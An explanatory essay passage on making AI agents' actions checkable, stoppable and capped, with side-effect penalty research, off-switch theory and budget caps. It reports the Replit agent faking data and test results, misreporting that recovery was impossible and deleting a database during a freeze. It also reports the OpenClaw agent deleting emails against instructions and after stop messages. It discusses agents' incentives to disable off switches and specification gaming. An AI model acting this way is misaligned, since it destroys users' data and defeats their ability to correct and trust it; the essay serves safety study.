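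The paper suggests adding a field to A2A that lists the evidence the delegator will require, such as a signed log of test results and the name of the program that must validate it. An agent that can't produce the evidence would have to decline the work. The procedure takes time and computation, so it could be skipped for short, predictable and unimportant tasks. Nobody has yet measured how many ordinary tasks could be split into parts that can be checked, or how often parts that pass their checks combine into a good result.

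### Writing down the result of the storage task

A postcondition is a checkable statement of what must be true when a task is finished. Suppose the company pays $9,000 a month to keep three equally expensive copies of every dataset. Let s₀ be the state before the agent starts, sₙ the state after its last operation, and L the list of items it may delete or alter. The company could require:

1. C(sₙ) ≤ C(s₀) − 2,500, where C is the monthly bill in dollars
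2. v(d, sₙ) ≥ 2 for every dataset d, where v counts verified copies
3. x(sₙ) = x(s₀) for every item x that is not on L

A copy counts as verified if software has just read the whole file and its checksum, a short code calculated from the contents, matches one recorded from a known good copy. The second clause therefore covers a case where a simple inventory failed. If copy C is corrupt, it doesn't count as verified, so the agent may delete C but must keep A and B.

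Writing the clauses down can also expose a contradiction before any damage occurs. Keeping two of the three copies limits the saving from deletion to a third of the bill, or $3,000. If the company had asked to save half, no set of deletions could have satisfied both clauses, and someone would have had to choose between money and safety before work began. An agent told only to halve the bill would have made that choice itself.

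Checking the result after the deletions would reveal a loss too late to prevent it. For this task, software can calculate the result from the proposed list and block the deletions if a clause would fail. It can also enforce the second clause as an invariant, a condition that must hold throughout the work. An agent that deleted all three copies and then restored two from an old tape would meet the postcondition but break the invariant, because the company's data would have depended on that tape for an hour.

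### Why "nothing else changes" is hard to define

The third clause is the hardest to check. While the agent works, employees edit files, programs write logs and the backup system discards old versions, so the final state will differ from s₀ in thousands of ways the agent didn't cause. The agent also can't avoid making some changes of its own, such as new entries in the activity log. AI researchers have long studied this as the frame problem, the difficulty of stating what an action leaves unchanged without listing everything.

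One workaround is to check only the items that the agent's own operations wrote to, which a record of its path would show. This excludes other people's edits, but it also misses the agent's indirect effects. Suppose the agent deletes a copy of a dataset, and a nightly program responds by removing the dataset from the company's search index. The check would miss that removal because the agent never wrote to the index. To attribute the removal to the agent, the check has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the agent's action.

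Researchers have studied this comparison in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by earning rewards. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty for side effects from the reward for the task:

r − β × d(s; b)

Here r is the reward, s is the current state and b is a baseline state. The function d measures how far s deviates from b, and β sets how heavily that deviation is penalized. A flat ban on irreversible changes, though simpler, would forbid a robot from breaking eggs to make an omelette. With a penalty, the robot still makes the omelette because the reward is large, but it walks around a vase when breaking it would save only a few seconds.

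### Measuring how much an agent has changed

A natural choice for d is whether the agent can still return to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues show that this measure doesn't reflect how much damage the agent does. Once the agent has broken one vase, it can't return to the baseline, so the penalty is already at its maximum and doesn't increase if the agent breaks a hundred more.

Their alternative, relative reachability, asks how many possible states the agent has put out of reach:

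d(s; b) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over all N possible states x, and R(s; x) measures how easily the agent could get from s to x, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the company has three datasets and each state is defined only by which of them survive, so there are eight possible states. While all three datasets exist, the agent can reach all eight states. After it destroys every copy of one dataset, it can no longer reach the four states containing that dataset, and d is 4/8, or 0.5. Destroying a second dataset raises d to 0.75, and destroying the third raises it to 0.875. If R measures only whether a state is reachable, deleting a spare copy does not raise d, because the agent can make another copy.

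The example also shows that the measure ignores how much a loss matters. It gives the same penalty, 0.5, for losing the customer records as for losing an old test file. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, perhaps learned from people's judgements. That would bring back some of the work of specifying what matters, which a general measure was supposed to avoid.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of additional goals and penalizes any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

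penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could achieve on goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The goals needn't resemble what the designer wants. Breaking an expensive machine interferes with many goals, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will usually avoid breaking the machine. In Turner and colleagues' small simulated worlds, five randomly generated goals were enough.

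The penalty applies to gains as well as losses in an agent's ability to pursue goals. Turner and colleagues want to discourage an agent from disabling its own off switch. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this, because disabling the switch would increase the agent's ability to pursue almost any goal.

### Compared with what?

Both measures need a baseline, and each obvious choice creates a problem of its own.

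| Baseline | State used for comparison | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world before the agent began | The agent has a reason to prevent changes by other people |
| Inaction from the start | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent has a reason to undo its own useful work |
| Inaction at each step | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The comparison can miss effects already in motion |

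Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the first problem with an agent in a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. If a customer ate a dish, the restaurant would no longer match its starting state, so the agent takes the dish off the belt first. A storage agent that also tried to preserve the starting state might restore a file that an employee had deliberately deleted.

Comparing the outcome with inaction from the start removes that incentive, because the employee would have deleted the file anyway. But suppose the company asks the agent to save a dataset that will expire at midnight, and the agent earns its reward by extending the expiry date. The dataset would have been lost if the agent had never acted, so the agent can then reduce its penalty by deleting it. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

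Comparing with inaction at each step avoids offsetting, since the agent is penalized for each change only once, when it makes it. However, this comparison can miss delayed damage. Suppose the agent changes a setting so that the company keeps backups for 30 days instead of 90. Immediately afterwards, every backup still exists, just as it would if the agent had skipped that action. At midnight the storage system deletes everything older than 30 days. By then the setting is already in place, so doing nothing at that step would have led to the same deletion. At both steps, the same backups exist as would have existed if the agent had done nothing, so it receives no penalty for destroying two months of backups. Comparing with inaction from the start would have revealed the loss, because in that baseline the setting never changed.

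In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent will shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps, and its only additional goal is to stay on. The penalty for disabling the switch at the first step should be 1/(1 − γ), where γ determines how much the agent values the future. At their usual setting of γ = 0.996, the penalty should be 250. The actual penalty is 1, because the comparison assumes that an agent that does nothing now could still disable the switch at the next step.

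The remedy is to simulate two futures, one from the state with the latest action and one from the state without it, with the agent doing nothing for some time in both, and then compare them. Turner and colleagues compare them at one later moment, while Krakovna and colleagues add up the differences over all later steps, giving less weight to distant ones. Both versions require a good model of what will happen. In the backup example, the simulation would have to include the midnight deletion.

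Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations in gridworlds, which are simple simulated worlds made of squares. The best possible score was 1, and 0 meant that the agent had behaved badly. In the sushi restaurant, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, while agents using either measure scored 0 when the baseline was the starting state, so a badly chosen penalty was worse than none. When the baseline was inaction at each step and the projection into the future was included, agents using either measure avoided all the bad behaviours the tests were designed to reveal.

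These tests overstate how well the method works, because the researchers tried several values of β and kept the one with the best score. The score reflected what the designers truly wanted, and a company with an incomplete specification lacks that information. Exact relative reachability also takes too much computation to use outside gridworlds. "Doing nothing" can be a poor standard for comparison, too. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing means crashing, which would spill any coffee in the car anyway, so the agent gets no added penalty for spilling it.

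*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation to scoring functions of any kind. It adjusts the strength of the penalty during use with a statistical method that guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. That guarantee is less reassuring when a single outcome could be the loss of the only database.

The storage company needs to make only small changes. The third clause should cover settings and scheduled jobs as well as files, and someone should repeat the check after those jobs have had time to run.

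### The Replit deletion

A code freeze is the strictest form of "nothing else changes", since it allows no changes at all. In July 2025, a Replit agent broke one while working for Jason Lemkin, an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. Lemkin was building an application by describing it to the agent, and he posted about the experiment on X almost every day.

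The trouble began before the deletion. By the fourth day, according to Gizmodo, the agent had invented people, overwritten real entries with fake ones, and built a fake algorithm that made the application appear to work. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, Lemkin complained on the eighth day that the agent kept covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and had misreported the result of a unit test, an automatic check on one piece of code.

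On the ninth day Lemkin found that the live database was gone. The written freeze allowed "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. SaaStr says that enforcing a freeze was impossible on Replit's platform. It also says it hadn't realized that a single database served both development and live use. Lemkin tried another freeze on 20 July, and he says the agent broke it within seconds.

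The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't recover the data because it had destroyed every version of the database. On 19 July, Lemkin posted that the rollback, a return to an earlier saved version, had worked after all. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) quotes this post and relies mainly on Lemkin's account. Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual. The Stack notes that Replit's own documentation said a rollback covers database changes.

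Accounts differ about the invented records. Huang writes that the agent fabricated 4,000 user records to cover the damage. The Register lists a database of 4,000 fictional people as a separate error, and Gizmodo's chronology has the agent inventing people days before the deletion. SaaStr says the agent tried to conceal the deletion, but not that it used invented records to do so. The accounts also leave unclear what Lemkin had forbidden eleven times in capital letters. SaaStr says it was code changes, but The Register quotes the remark right after describing the fictional people.

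Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on 20 July that the agent had deleted production data, and called it "unacceptable". He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve its rollbacks and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. NDTV reported that he also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. He said the agent had made the false statement about recovery because it lacked access to the right internal documentation. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze. Most other details come from Lemkin's posts and screenshots. These include the agent's claim that it had "panicked", which is no better as evidence than the PocketOS agent's confession.

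### Why an agent can't certify its own result

Huang says that Lemkin's request to build a database had no formal outcome specification. That is true of the application, but the freeze specified an exact outcome, which was that the live database would not change. Comparing record counts before and after would have revealed the deletion at once, but the freeze was only an instruction to the agent.

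Lemkin instead learned about the state of his project largely from the agent, which wrongly reported that broken code worked and that the deleted data could not be recovered. The second error could have done more harm than the deletion, because someone who believes recovery is impossible may stop trying or overwrite the backups. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's statement.

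An agent's report can be unreliable even if the agent isn't lying, because it may misunderstand its own work, lack the relevant documentation or generate whatever answer seems most likely. Verification therefore has to use evidence that the agent can't create or change. If the postcondition is "the database holds at least 1,200 executive records", an agent with permission to add records can satisfy it with fictional people. Comparing each record with a checksum that another program stored before the work began would reveal the fictional ones.

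A second model is a more independent verifier than the agent itself, but Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could hide instructions in its work to mislead the model that checks it.

### Tasks that resist a specification

Many useful requests have no checkable end state. Tomašev and colleagues mention open-ended research and designing "a compelling logo". A delegator could split the logo task into parts that software can check, such as the file format, the colours and whether the company's name is legible, but a logo could pass every check and still be dull. For such tasks the paper recommends that a person judge successive drafts. This is sensible, but it means that nobody has agreed the outcome before work begins. People often discover what they want only after seeing versions they dislike. Requiring Lemkin to specify his application fully in advance would have removed most of the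 attraction of building it by conversation.

Even when a task has a clear result, its specification will leave something out. The storage company's three clauses can all hold when the agent finishes, but if one of the two remaining copies becomes corrupt a week later, the analysts who need the data every morning could be left with only the slow archive. The company could add a clause about retrieval time, but only if somebody thought of it. Turner and colleagues quote a 2016 warning from Amodei and others that an objective focused on one aspect of the world "may implicitly express indifference" to the rest. An agent that takes the clauses literally has no reason to keep the data quickly available to the analysts.

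Agents can also meet a check while defeating its purpose, which researchers call specification gaming. A storage agent could put both verified copies on the same disk, where a single failure would destroy them. PocketOS's hosting company created a similar risk by keeping a volume's backups on the volume itself. The storage agent could also reduce the bill by moving data to another department's account. Gaps between a check and its purpose matter more when an agent's success depends more on passing the check, and a capable agent may find gaps that its user would miss.

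Supporters can accept all of this and still defend partial specifications. To be useful, a specification only has to exclude the worst outcomes. Requiring that every dataset keep two verified copies allows many disappointing results, but it rules out the loss of a whole dataset, whichever commands the agent uses and in whatever order. Few permissions can prevent that loss while still allowing deletions. The same approach works for open-ended tasks. Nobody can specify in advance what a research agent should discover, but a company can require that it spend no more than $200, send nothing outside the company and leave the live database unchanged.

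This reply holds only if the check runs before an irreversible step and uses evidence from outside the agent. The check also protects only against disasters that someone can name. Those are often easier to list than good results, because most companies know which few losses would ruin them.

### Delegating a task or granting a licence

Huang takes from the DeepMind proposal a distinction between delegating a task and granting a licence. He argues that if nobody can formally specify the expected outcome, the user has granted a licence. By this standard, most open-ended use of agents is licensing. When it goes wrong, who is responsible for a result that nobody specified is partly a legal question.

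Distinguishing a task from a licence is useful because they call for different precautions. Someone who delegates a task can rely on checking the result. Because that isn't enough for a licence, whoever grants one has to decide how much discretion to allow and how much damage to risk. A user who types "build me an app" and connects the live database has granted a very broad licence, perhaps believing they assigned a task.

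Huang presents granting a licence and delegating a task as alternatives, but most real requests combine them. "Cut our storage costs" alone gives the agent a licence over everything it can reach. Adding the three clauses on cost, copies and unlisted items makes those parts of the request a delegated task, but the agent keeps a licence over whatever the clauses leave open, including which two copies to keep. If it keeps the copy in the slow archive, the company may be annoyed, but the agent has stayed within the terms.

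## Why stop commands fail to halt the damage

A user who gives an agent broad permission to act may expect to be able to stop it if something goes wrong. In February 2026, a researcher at Meta found that she couldn't use her phone to stop an agent that was deleting her email.

### The OpenClaw incident

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was running OpenClaw on a Mac mini. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and control through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. Her agent had gained her trust by managing a test inbox well for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

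Yue then connected the agent to her real inbox and told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting emails. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, she explains that the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction.

Willison also describes Yue's screenshot of the chat, in which the agent was running commands with comments such as "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" and "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue sent four messages between 6:00 and 6:03 PM, first asking what it was doing and finally writing "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent carried on. She wrote that she had to run to the computer "like I was defusing a bomb". IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that she later told the agent she couldn't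 stop it until she "killed all the processes on the host".

Accounts differ on how many emails the OpenClaw agent deleted. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports more than 200, while an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) gives only "hundreds". ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher's Emails* reports that the agent deleted everything indiscriminately, but the "nuclear option" in the screenshot spared recent messages and any on a list to keep. These reports, like the one by Krebs on Security (2026), rely on Yue's posts and screenshots, so they don't independently confirm the cause or the count.

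### How compaction can remove an instruction

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Compaction keeps an agent's working record within that limit by replacing the older parts with a summary. The model loses anything the summary omits. Here the record included the emails the agent had read. Yue had stated the condition in a few words before the agent read a huge inbox, so a summary could easily have left it out.

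The test inbox had not triggered compaction, so weeks of good results on it provided no evidence about what the agent would do after compaction. A more useful test would have filled the record until the software compacted it, then checked whether the agent still waited for approval.

After the incident the agent told Yue, "I violated it. You're right to be upset." Like the PocketOS agent's confession, this reply is weak evidence of what happened earlier. The agent may still have had the rule, or it may have been repeating what Yue had just told it when she complained that it was deleting emails without her approval. Permission to read email but not delete it would have protected the inbox whether or not the model remembered her instruction.

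### What happened to Yue's messages

OpenClaw's software checks whether an incoming message is a stop command. If it is, the software aborts the run without relying on the model to stop. It passes any other message to the model to read and act on.

OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a code change made soon after the incident, shows that the software had previously recognized only `/stop` and the words stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. The command had to be the entire message. The table applies the old and new rules to what Yue sent.

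| Yue's message | Time | Stop command under the old rules? | Stop command after the update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question about what the agent was doing | 6:00 PM | No | No |
| "Do not do that" | 6:01 PM | No | Yes |
| "Stop don't do anything" | 6:02 PM | No | Yes |
| "STOP OPENCLAW" | 6:03 PM | No | Yes |

If Yue's copy used the old rules, the single word "stop" would have triggered an abort, but "STOP OPENCLAW" was ordinary text.

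OpenClaw's *Command queue* describes four settings for an ordinary message that arrives during a run. "Followup" and "collect" hold the message until the run ends. "Steer", the current default, inserts it before the model's next decision, and "interrupt" aborts the run and starts a new one with the latest message. It isn't clear which setting applied to Yue's agent. Under "followup" or "collect", the model would have received her messages only after it had finished deleting.

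Even "steer" lets a command that is already running finish. If the agent's "keep looping" command ran the whole loop as one shell command, a message sent with "steer" would have had to wait for the loop to end, and the model might still not have followed it.

OpenClaw (2026) released the new rules in version 2026.2.24 on 25 February, two days after Yue's post. The code change doesn't mention her, but it adds phrases including "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything". Its automated tests still required the software to ignore "do not do that". According to OpenClaw's 2026 release notes, the developers had made that phrase a stop command too by the time of the release, and had added stop words in several other languages.

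A stop phrase must still be the whole message, apart from punctuation at the end. "Stop deleting my emails" isn't on the current list of stop phrases in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*. Looser matching would catch more emergencies, but it might also abort a run when a user writes "stop at item 20".

Recognized commands can fail too. OpenClaw drops commands from senders who aren't on its list of permitted users, according to AllThings.How. Until a fix in June, `/stop` also did nothing during a long compaction the user had requested, according to Openclaw Newsletter (2026).

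### Stopping an agent without its cooperation

The important difference is therefore whether the model has to act on the stop command. Travelling through a chat app is not the important difference, because `/stop` does that too.

| Way to stop | What has to act | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat message | The model | Everything, if the model doesn't read it or doesn't comply |
| Recognized stop command | The software that runs the agent | Other sessions, scheduled jobs and background programs |
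| Ending the process | The computer's operating system | Copies on other machines and work that other services have accepted |
| Revoking a credential | The service that accepts the credential | Anything the agent can do with other credentials |

When the operating system forcibly ends an agent's process, the agent can't refuse or delay, but someone needs access to the computer to do this, which is why Yue had to run. Revoking the agent's access to her email would have worked wherever the agent was running, if the email service rejected the old credential at once. Some services accept a token until it expires. An agent may also have more than one credential, as at PocketOS, where the agent found a token in an unrelated file.

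Other agents also require users to know what each control does. In GitHub's Copilot tool, pressing Esc cancels the current operation only if no permission request is open and no prompts are queued. If a request is open, Esc refuses it and the agent continues. If prompts are queued, Esc clears them but leaves the current operation running. GitHub's *cancel and roll back* recommends Ctrl+C to stop everything. In Claude Code, Ctrl+C interrupts the current response, but users must press a separate key combination twice to end agents working in the background.

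*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that 20 of 30 widely used agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four autonomous agents had no documented way to stop them: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, operators could only stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. They may hesitate to do that when one agent is misbehaving and fifty others are serving customers.

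Staufer and colleagues also found that users of Browser Use's agent and Perplexity's Comet couldn't easily intervene once a task had started. Their survey used public information up to the end of 2025 and didn't test any of the controls. An agent may therefore have controls that public sources don't describe, and a documented control can still fail in an emergency, as OpenClaw's did.

### How much damage happens before the halt

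When an agent does harm at a steady rate, the damage before it halts is

D = r × (t_notice + t_decide + t_deliver + t_effect)

r is the rate of harm. The four times are how long a person takes to notice the problem, to decide to stop the agent, and to deliver the command, and how long the command takes to work.

Suppose an agent deletes two emails a second. Its user takes 35 seconds to notice, 10 to decide and 10 to send a stop command, which takes effect 5 seconds later. In those 60 seconds, the agent deletes 120 emails. Even if the user could send the command instantly and it took effect immediately, the agent would still delete 90.

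Yue had noticed a problem by 6:00, but at 6:03 she was still trying to send a stop command that worked. The real deletion rate isn't known, but at two emails a second, the agent would have deleted 360 in those three minutes alone. When nobody is watching an agent, the time to notice a problem is usually much longer than the other delays. If an hour passed before anyone considered stopping it, the agent would delete 7,200 emails at the same rate. In the survey by Staufer and colleagues, 12 of the 30 agents either provided no usage monitoring or notified users only when they reached a usage limit.

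The formula assumes that harm builds up gradually. A single destructive call does all its damage at once, so a stop command helps only if it arrives before the call. PocketOS lost its volume in nine seconds, and nothing in that time gave anyone a reason to intervene. For such calls, a permission, a review or an enforced delay has to be in place beforehand.

### What continues after a stop

Even a stop command that works immediately may cover only part of what the agent has started. In OpenClaw, `/stop` aborts the current run, clears the messages waiting in that session and stops any sub-agents that the run created. When a stop covers a whole session, OpenClaw cancels waiting messages before it aborts the active run, because otherwise the next message could start new work in a partly stopped session.

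A stop command may not end all the work an agent has started. OpenClaw runs scheduled jobs separately from conversations, so stopping a conversation may not stop a job that the agent scheduled for midnight. Under OpenClaw's current instructions, users end a program that the agent left running in the background by asking the agent to run a kill command, which relies on the agent's cooperation.

Ending the whole process stops more of this work, but some of it may resume when the software restarts. According to OpenClaw's documentation, a run cancelled through the "interrupt" setting won't resume after a restart, which suggests that some other interrupted runs can. OpenClaw also saves some messages from apps such as Telegram and may retry them if the agent hadn't started on them. The operator therefore needs to check what the software has saved before restarting the agent.

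Effects outside the agent's computer are even harder to stop. In the earlier example of the shortened backup period, the midnight deletion would go ahead even if someone stopped the agent before then. Any access token the agent has created normally remains valid after the agent stops. An agent at another company that has accepted part of the task may not receive the stop command. A complete stop requires a list of these effects and a way to cancel each one. Undoing effects that have already happened is a separate problem.

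### When halting is worse than finishing

When an agent is deleting emails one by one, stopping sooner is always better, because each deletion is a separate loss. Other tasks are safe at the beginning and the end but not in the middle, so stopping them partway can leave them in an unsafe state.

Suppose an agent is moving 1,000 customer records from an old database to a new one. It copies each record, deletes the original, and switches the company's application to the new database when all the records have moved. If someone halts it after 400 records, the application still reads the old database, so 400 customers seem to have disappeared. Switching the application early would hide the other 600 instead. Letting the agent run for two more minutes would have left every record where the application could find it.

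How the company stops the agent also affects the repair. If it ends the agent's process, an engineer can use the same credential to finish the move or put the 400 records back, but if it revokes the credential, the engineer needs other access first. The company should halt the move at once, despite the disruption, when the next step would do more harm than leaving the work unfinished, such as when the new database turns out to be open to the public and every further record adds to a leak.

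Databases solve a smaller version of this problem with transactions, which group several changes so that either all take effect or none does, even if the program fails partway through. But an agent's task may also involve files, emails and other companies' services, and no single transaction covers all of them. The agent can reduce the danger by changing the order of its work. If it copies every record, checks the copies, switches the application to the copies and only then deletes the originals, a halt at any point leaves the application with a complete set of records, unless customers are changing them during the move.

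Researchers have studied this problem less than whether an agent will accept a stop at all. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) considers interruptions that an agent knows about in advance, such as a nightly shutdown at 2 a.m. Orseau and Armstrong want the agent to prepare its current tasks so that the shutdown does as little harm as possible, and they note that this "may require a completely different solution" from the one they propose for interruptions in general.

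### Agents with a reason to resist

In Yue's account, the agent had lost an instruction, and the software hadn't recognized her messages as stop commands. Nothing in her account suggests that the agent was trying to avoid being stopped. An agent that receives a stop command and has a reason to prevent it from working is a different problem. OpenAI's long-running model sometimes worked around a check, which is closer to this problem but isn't the same as resisting shutdown.

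Orseau and Armstrong study how an agent that learns from rewards could learn to avoid being shut down. In their example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 for sorting. The robot learns to stay inside, even though its designers consider the outside work more important. A robot that could disable its off button might learn to do that instead.

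Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour, not as an event in its environment. If π is the agent's normal policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, its behaviour becomes

θI × π_INT + (1 − θI) × π

I is 1 when someone has called for an interruption and 0 otherwise. π_INT is the behaviour the interruption imposes, such as standing still or stepping away from a cliff. θ is the probability that the agent obeys the interruption. It starts below 1 and approaches 1 over time, so interruptions sometimes fail early in training. Starting below 1 keeps frequent interruptions from preventing the agent from learning its task.

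An agent is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again, so it has no reason to avoid the stop button. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning, a common learning method, can have this property. After each action, Q-learning updates its estimates using the best action available next, even if an interruption forces the agent to do something else. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the action the agent actually takes next, so the agent learns that some situations lead to interruptions that reduce its reward. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it instead uses the action the agent's normal policy would have chosen.

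These proofs assume that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, so they don't cover permanent losses, such as deleting the only copy of a file. The paper also has a weaker result for worlds with irreversible mistakes, but it applies to an idealized agent that no computer could run. The paper leaves open whether policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly, can easily be made safely interruptible. Developers often use such methods to train language models.

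Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, address an agent that can reason about being switched off. An agent that is sure of its goal usually has a reason to disable the switch, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In their game, a robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot wants whatever the person wants but isn't sure what that is. Its incentive to wait is

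Δ = E[p(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

U is the action's value to the person, p(U) is the probability that the person allows it, and E is an average over the agent's uncertainty. Suppose an agent thinks there is an 80% chance that deleting a batch of emails is worth 10 to its user and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Acting immediately is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the agent waits and she blocks the deletion only when it is bad, the average is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the agent has a reason to leave the off switch working.

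This incentive depends on the user's judgement. If she misjudges a fraction e of both good and bad deletions, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, and the agent does better by ignoring her once e exceeds one third. Testers in Anthropic's study approved 86.4% of dangerous commands. A user who approved bad deletions at that rate, along with every good one, would reduce the benefit of waiting from 4 to about 0.5. Even a small penalty for delay, which the game leaves out, could then outweigh that benefit.

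Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) similarly describes the danger of an agent that is too certain about what a person wants and knows that the person is irrational. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the model to tasks with many steps, in which an agent repeatedly chooses whether to act or ask. In this version, the incentive to ask comes from rewards the agent has learned, not from built-in uncertainty about what the person wants.

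Safe interruptibility keeps an agent from learning to avoid interruptions, and the off-switch game gives an agent a reason to accept them. Both assume that the stop button works, so neither would have helped Yue's messages reach her agent. But by the reasoning of the off-switch game, an agent sufficiently uncertain about which emails she wanted to keep would have proposed the deletions and waited, even after compaction removed her instruction to do so.

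## The case for capping damage and making it reversible

A company that carefully reviews its agents' commands will still approve some harmful ones, and sometimes nobody will notice in time to stop the agent. Some engineers therefore limit the total an agent can delete, spend or send, and make as many of its effects reversible as they can.

Capping damage and making it reversible doesn't require anyone to predict how an agent will go wrong. A permission rule works only if it covers the harmful operation, and a postcondition only if it describes the harmful result. But a limit of 100 deletions holds whether the agent misread its instructions, guessed at a file's location or followed instructions in a stranger's email.

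### Counting across the whole task

A cumulative cap limits a quantity, such as records deleted, dollars spent or messages sent, over an entire task. Let q(a) be the amount that operation a would use, and Q the amount the agent has used so far. The system permits the operation only if

Q + q(a) ≤ B

where B is the cap. It then adds q(a) to Q in the same indivisible step. If each unit can do at most k of harm, the total harm from the counted operations can't exceed k × B, however many there are. A system can also pause the agent at a lower threshold, such as 80% of B, and ask a person whether to continue.

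Agents can get around a limit on the size of a single operation without trying to. Suppose a storage service accepts at most 100 deletions per request and an agent wants to make 600. The service rejects the request with an error message that includes the maximum, so the agent sends six requests of 100. It has used the service correctly, but a reviewer who would have questioned 600 deletions sees only routine requests.

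An accident from September 2026 shows how a cap can help with a danger nobody foresaw. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, which relies on a Reddit post that has since disappeared, a developer told Claude Code to rebuild a test copy of a project without touching the working files. The old test copy contained 614 "junctions", which look like folders but point to another location, in this case the working files. During cleanup, the agent followed the junctions and deleted about 55,550 files, when it should have deleted only about 7,300.

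A cap of 8,000 deletions would have saved at least 40,000 of the 48,218 live files, even if nobody had thought about junctions. But the cap would have had to count files rather than commands, because one command can delete a whole folder.

### A cap on the storage task

Suppose the company that pays $9,000 a month for three copies of everything has 600 datasets of equal size. Each of its 1,800 copies then costs $5 a month, and the agent must delete 500 to save $2,500 a month. A cap of 500 deletions lets it finish the job and prevents it from deleting everything.

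A cap of 500 deletions still allows the agent to destroy all three copies of 166 datasets. If the agent must pause after the first 30 deletions, it can destroy at most ten datasets before someone checks the work. Requiring two verified copies of every dataset protects the data more directly, and the cap limits the loss if that safeguard fails, for example because the inventory is wrong.

If the datasets vary in size, the company can cap both the number of deletions and the total terabytes deleted. With only a cap on number, the agent could remove the largest datasets, and with only a cap on terabytes, it could remove hundreds of small ones.

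### Agents that share a budget

A cap has to cover all the agents working on a task together. *Global Coherence* (2026) gives an example in which two agents share a budget of 10 and each spends 6. Each amount is within the budget on its own, but together they come to 12. The agents can't prevent this by checking their own spending more carefully, because neither sees the total.

One remedy is a single ledger that checks the total before any spending takes effect. Another is to divide the budget into quotas, although one agent then can't use what another has left over. *Concordat* (2026), a system for coordinating agents, takes the second approach. When an agent hands work to another, it gives up part of its own allowance, so the two can't spend the same money. An early version let an agent increase its own allowance by transferring a negative amount to another agent, but the developers fixed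 this in the next version.

An agent's budget needs to cover its sub-agents too, or the agent could get a new budget by creating a sub-agent. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), sub-agents draw on their parent's budget, repeated requests for extra access use up progressively more of it, and requests that exceed the budget go to the owner. *Bounded Agents* (2026) carries the amount already used down each chain of delegation. If an attacker takes over a sub-agent, the remaining budget and the sub-agent's own permissions limit the damage.

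### Knight Capital and Rule 15c3-5

Financial regulators required limits on totals long before companies used AI agents. In November 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers and dealers with market access to have controls reasonably designed to block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset limit on total credit or capital. They must also have controls to block apparent duplicates and erroneous orders, using limits on price or size for each order or over a short period to catch the errors.

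The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened on 1 August 2012 at a broker that lacked these controls. Knight accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, which used no AI model, divided large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders. An old feature of the router had counted the shares traded and stopped when it had filled the parent order. Knight stopped using the feature in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting to another part of the program and did not retest the old code.

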